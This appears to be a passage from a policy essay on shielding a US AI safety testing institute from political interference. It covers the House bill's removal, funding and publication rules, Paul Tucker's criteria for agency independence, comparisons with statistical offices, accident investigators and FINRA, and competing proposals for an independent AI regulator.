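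After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress might not be able to add full protection from removal. Older decisions allowed such protection for some lower-ranking officers with narrow duties, and a center director who regulates no one has a better claim to it than the Federal Trade Commission members who lost theirs in that case. It is uncertain whether that exception would survive a new case.

A duty to explain a dismissal would be legally safer but easier to ignore. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A judge found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them.

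The publication rules could reinforce the center's silence about American models. The director "may" publish an evaluation after NIST's normal internal review, but anything a company shares with the center must stay confidential unless the company agrees to release it. The text leaves unclear whether this covers the center's own results from testing a model the company provided. If it does, American developers would have a legal veto over reports on their unreleased models, while the center could report freely on Chinese models that anyone can download.

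The bill keeps the shared information confidential to make it less risky for a developer to cooperate. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company. A minister could not give a company that protection without legislation.

Each year the Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on new AI capabilities that matter for national security. This would make a change of direction harder to hide from legislators, although the Secretary, whose decisions they want to check, would write the report.

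International work is also optional. The director may share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries. This would give the center clear authority to take part in the network, but a government that wanted to leave could stop using that authority.

Finally, the center's statute would expire five years after it became law. If the bill became law in December 2026, the protection would last through the 2028 presidential election and end in December 2031, during the next president's term. The center could probably continue after that under NIST's general powers, as it does today, but the commerce secretary could again rename or close it. Expiry dates are common in American law and force Congress to review its decisions. They also require supporters to win a new majority to renew the statute, while a permanent statute would require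 opponents to win a majority to end the center.

### Why authorised money may never arrive

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the center's present appropriation and about a quarter of what Britain planned to spend on its institute in 2026/27. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He hoped to have a better figure by the time the bill reached the full House.

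The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, suggests in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps receive even more money than the amendments proposed, but he warns against authorising it in a way that could "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on technical experts whom the center could hire outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The limit matters because the center competes with AI companies for staff.

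Even an authorisation of $100 million would have provided no money by itself. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and states how much Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed every year, that lets an agency spend money from the Treasury. Different committees write the two laws, and the appropriations committees may provide less than the authorised amount, or nothing.

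Congress can appropriate much less than it authorises. A 2022 law on science and computer chips authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, or 58% of that. Conversely, Congress has appropriated money for the center without any act that authorises it by name.

Even after Congress appropriates money, an administration may still withhold it. In August 2025 the Trump administration withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid that Congress had already approved. It asked Congress to cancel the money so late that the legal authority to spend it would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let the administration keep most of the money frozen while a lawsuit continued. The center would have a secure income only if Congress gave it a source outside the annual budget, such as the fees that pay for the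 Comptroller's office, and the House bill does not do this.

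## Should an AI safety institute be shielded from elected government?

The main House bill would leave the US institute's director and publications open to political pressure. Some people would see this as an advantage, because voters can replace politicians but not protected officials. The case for legal protection is strongest for test results, which lose their value if readers suspect that a minister has edited them. It is weakest for choosing the institute's aims and for any power to block a model's release, since a democracy normally leaves such decisions to politicians.

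### Tucker's tests

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a senior official at the Bank of England until 2013, set out conditions for giving an agency this kind of protection. He calls an agency independent only if it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have job security and its budget does not need annual approval. By this definition the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, is not independent, because Congress votes on its budget every year.

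Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Independence makes sense when politicians cannot credibly commit to a policy that the public wants, such as low inflation. But governments have trouble committing to almost everything, including tax policy, and few people want an unelected board to set taxes. Tucker therefore adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. He thinks a legislature should delegate only after wide public debate, and only if all seven conditions hold.

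| Condition | Interest rates | Bank supervision | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state and monitor the goal | Yes | Partly: the aim is vague and much of the work is secret | Partly: subjects are easy to list, quality is hard to judge |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes | Yes | Yes for weapons and cyberattacks, no for bias |
| Politicians have a problem of credible commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes for reporting bad results |
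| The instruments work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Partly | Outside experts exist, but methods are immature |
| The agency makes no major choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly | Partly | Yes for testing, no for blocking a release |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Yes | Weakly | Weakly while results are secret |
| Public esteem rewards officials who keep to the goal | Yes | Less clearly | Too early to tell |

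Interest rates come closest to passing every test. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank has met its goal, and there is no serious political demand for high and volatile inflation.

Tucker is much more critical of bank supervision, which he calls a "trust us" regime. Supervisors cannot publish a bank's condition, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. The legal aim, usually "safety and soundness", gives legislators little to check that work against. Tucker would keep supervisors independent but have politicians approve a standard for how much stress the banking system must withstand. He suggests, for example, a limit on how often a severe crisis should be expected. Money and Banking still finds the case for independence compelling, because politicians are tempted to enjoy a credit boom while it lasts.

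AI testing has a similar difficulty with its goal. A legislature could tell an institute to measure whether models help people make biological weapons. It could easily check that the institute had done this, but checking that the work was done well is harder. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), whose co-author Tabassi was the US institute's first chief technology officer, points out that there is no settled science of testing advanced models. Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, and published results often omit their uncertainty. A general duty to promote "AI safety" would be even harder to monitor because the phrase has several meanings. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) counts at least four, from research on alignment to the design of regulators.

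Public preferences look stable for only part of an institute's work. Two American administrations and three British prime ministers kept tests for cyberattacks and weapons, while work on bias and discrimination did not last in either country. By Tucker's standard, a legislature could safely delegate the tests but should keep debating the work on bias and discrimination.

With AI safety testing, governments face a narrower version of the commitment problem they face with inflation. A government wants the public and its allies to trust its tests, but it also has a reason to soften a bad report on a company whose investment it wants. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw and the institute always finds it. If it reports honestly, a clean report means a sound model. If ministers turn half of the bad reports into clean ones, 90 models get clean reports and ten of those, or 11%, are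 seriously flawed. Readers cannot tell which ten, so they trust all 90 reports less, which also hurts the makers of the 80 sound models. Ministers have some reason to be honest, because outside researchers may later find the flaws.

### Aims, tests, results and the power to block

Tucker would have the legislature set an agency's aims after a public debate. That rules out both a protected board that picks its own aims and a minister who changes them by letter, as Peter Kyle did in 2025. The best argument for protecting aims is that a minister who cannot suppress a finding can still remove its subject from the agency's remit. Listing the subjects in a statute would largely prevent this while leaving the choice to elected legislators.

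There is more reason to protect how tests are run. Small technical choices can change a score by several points, as the network's first joint exercise showed, and a minister has no legitimate interest in a particular score. Choosing which models to test is more political, because a government could spare a favoured company. An institute could limit this by publishing a rule in advance, such as testing every model above a certain level of ability. Tucker similarly wants agencies to publish the principles that will guide their discretion. When tests need secret information about weapons or attackers, Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group of intelligence officials supply it but not write the tests.

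Protecting an institute's freedom to publish its advice takes no decisions away from elected politicians. An institute without regulatory powers is already the kind of expert adviser that Tucker prefers to an independent agency, so it does not have to pass all his tests. But his argument depends on the advice being public, because voters cannot know that a minister ignored advice if the minister can hide it.

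The UK institute shows that a unit inside a ministry can publish unwelcome results without legal protection, though it would need that protection if ministers stopped tolerating such reports. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a general way to defeat the model's safeguards and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

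Secrecy is sometimes justified, because details of a dangerous ability can help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details. Under Tucker's principles, any power of politicians to overrule an agency should be explicit in the statute, and they should have to use it openly. A minister could then withhold a test report on security grounds, but would have to tell the legislature. In June 2026, American officials reportedly gave an instruction to pause public reports, and such a rule would have put that instruction on record.

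Blocking a release raises the hardest choices about who gains and who loses. A delay costs the developer money, helps its rivals and keeps a useful product from the public. Someone has to weigh those losses against a danger that current tests measure poorly. Yet this is probably also where a government that has promised to stop dangerous models will be most tempted to break its promise, because it will face intense lobbying when an important model is ready. As a compromise, the institute could publish a recommendation and a minister could make the decision and give reasons.

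An institute with the legal power to block releases would also need enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for compulsory testing by the US institute that would not let the institute stop a release. Developers could go ahead if the institute missed a deadline, so the requirement would bind them only when the institute could finish testing on time.

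American constitutional law may also make it easier to protect an institute's publication of test results than a power to block products. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) leaves open whether Congress can limit the president's power to remove the heads of bodies that exercise no executive power. An institute that only tests and publishes might be such a body, but one that licenses or blocks products almost certainly would not.

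### The democratic objection and the reply

Tucker himself gives a strong version of the democratic objection. People can be furious with a government and still accept the system because they can vote the government out, but they have no such power over central bankers or regulators. When these officials fail badly, as bank supervisors did before 2008, the anger may turn against the system.

The majority in *Slaughter* argued that voters cannot tell whom to blame when several protected officials share power. It quoted James Madison, who said in 1789 that every official should depend on the president, "and the President on the community". The majority also doubted that protection produces neutral experts, because officials who are free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), published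 by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns for limits on government, is blunter. It describes protected commissioners as officials who could set policy and punish people "with no meaningful check on their power".

Some economists make a similar case against independent central banks. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the old justification had weakened because inflation was now too low rather than too high. He said monetary policy had also moved closer to matters that elected governments normally decide, such as exchange rates and who gets credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates angered voters with savings. He added that a government in control of the money supply could raise funds through inflation without asking the legislature for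 taxes.

The return of high inflation in 2021 weakened Summers's premise, but his wider point that a reason for protecting an agency can expire applies to AI. A statute written around the dangers of 2026 might protect an institute that was testing for the wrong things by 2030. Experts and the public may also worry about different things. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

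Defenders of independence reply that elected politicians can hold an agency to account without directing it. Legislators can question its head at hearings, require it to publish its reasons, and amend or repeal its statute. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, stresses that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object publicly and explicitly. Voters cannot judge a politician's private instruction to an unprotected director.

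Congress keeps some of these tools after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate approval of nominees, a minimum number of members for a decision, and voting rules that require support from the minority party. Such rules could stop a president from controlling a commission alone, but they could also leave the commission unable to act.

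This reply is convincing only if the agency's work is visible. A hearing would achieve little if the test results were secret, just as it would if a bank's condition were secret. The worst arrangement would be an institute whose head had a protected term but could not publish, since voters could neither remove the head nor judge the work. Legislative override is also a weaker check in the United States than in Britain, where laws are easier to change.

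Tucker's demand for public debate is also unmet. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, describes Congress as unprepared and far from agreement with the president on what government should do. Baird wants a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role, like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. A commission would delay any permanent protection, but an institute whose aims both parties supported would be harder to attack later.

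### Dependence on the companies

An institute independent of ministers would still need money, specialists and access to models, all of which AI companies have. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so the US institute's $10 million appropriation would employ about ten. Companies could easily pay for more, but Nguyen and colleagues compare company funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the firms whose securities they rated. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 crisis.

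Leaving the ministry could also make it harder for the institute to get access to models, since a small independent body has less to offer companies than a government does. The institute would therefore need a legal right to test models before it became independent, or at the same time.

Several remedies concern funding. Thomas would charge the firms that supply computing power, with a minimum and maximum rate set in law, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards. They would also combine funding and access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

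Companies could also lose the power to choose their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to be lenient in the hope of being rehired.

Other remedies concern the board, and the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board has 22 to 25 seats, with ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. That leaves 11 to 14 for public members, which is exactly half at the smallest size. For an AI body, Thomas would have independent members outnumber industry members by two or three, but would require most industry members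 to support each new independent member. This would give the companies a veto over the people who are supposed to check them. Thomas's reason is that companies will respect members they have helped to choose. A funding rule in law looks safer because it does not depend on who sits on the board.

### Statisticians, investigators and researchers

Other public bodies protect findings without having a central bank's powers.

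| Model | What it produces | Main protection | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Figures on the economy and population | Release dates announced in advance | Governments can still dismiss its head |
| Accident investigator | Causes and recommendations | Legal access to evidence, published reports | Usually works after the harm |
| Accounting standards board | Rules for company accounts | Full-time members without ties to firms | Needs regulators to enforce the rules |
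| Endowed research institute | Studies and ideas | Its own money | No right to see models |

A statistical office announces when it will release a figure, so the public would notice if a minister delayed a bad one. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics also stopped showing ministers its figures in advance. An AI institute could promise a report within, say, 30 days of a model's public release. But a timetable does not protect the person in charge. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak job figures, though the bureau continued to publish.

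The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, but does not have to accept them. This arrangement is close to Tucker's idea of an expert who advises in public while a politician decides. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is still part of the transport ministry, but the law requires it to publish its final reports. An AI institute could stay inside a ministry too if a statute protected its findings.

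The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation, is another example from inside a ministry. ABC News contrasts AI testing with the agency's practice of crashing cars into walls and sharing the data with the public. The agency can buy those cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot refuse a test, whereas no one can buy an AI model before its release.

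Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of international accounting standards. The profession set up its own committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for decades. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board whose members worked full-time and gave up their ties to firms, and since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Gadinis presents this as an alternative to a government agency, but in his own account the board became independent only because a powerful agency, the SEC, insisted.

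Wallsten proposes an endowed institute with about fourteen scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. If it spent 4% of its endowment annually, it would need an endowment of $300 million. The donor could not take the money back, so neither ministers nor companies could threaten the budget. But the institute would study the incentives of companies and governments rather than test models, so it could complement a safety institute but not replace one.

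### Proposals for an independent AI body

The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to turn the US institute into an independent security and regulatory agency outside its department. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also favours independence in principle. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a commission of five members who could make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, but Sunstein thinks Congress is probably not allowed to protect them from dismissal. A president could publicly promise not to remove them without cause, though no court could enforce the promise. People would still have to trust a politician who is free to change his mind, which is the problem independence is meant to solve.

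The Trump administration considered a different design in July 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator that would report to the SEC. By September, Gadinis described the plan's regulator as reporting to a Treasury official. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days before the Bloomberg report. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

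Supporters like this model because the president cannot dismiss the board of a private body. The protection is only partial. In Thomas's version, the president could dismiss the head of a government agency that would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new independent board members.

Others object to leaving so much to industry. In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises for AI, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and harms the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must do the independent checking first, because a private market for it does not yet exist. It adds that government could later hand over some of the work but should always keep the authority to step in.

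Nguyen and colleagues add that allied governments will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards, and propose reserving seats for those governments. Thomas would instead split the US institute. Its testing of new models would move to the industry-funded body's government supervisor, while its international work would stay at NIST, with no more protection than it has now.
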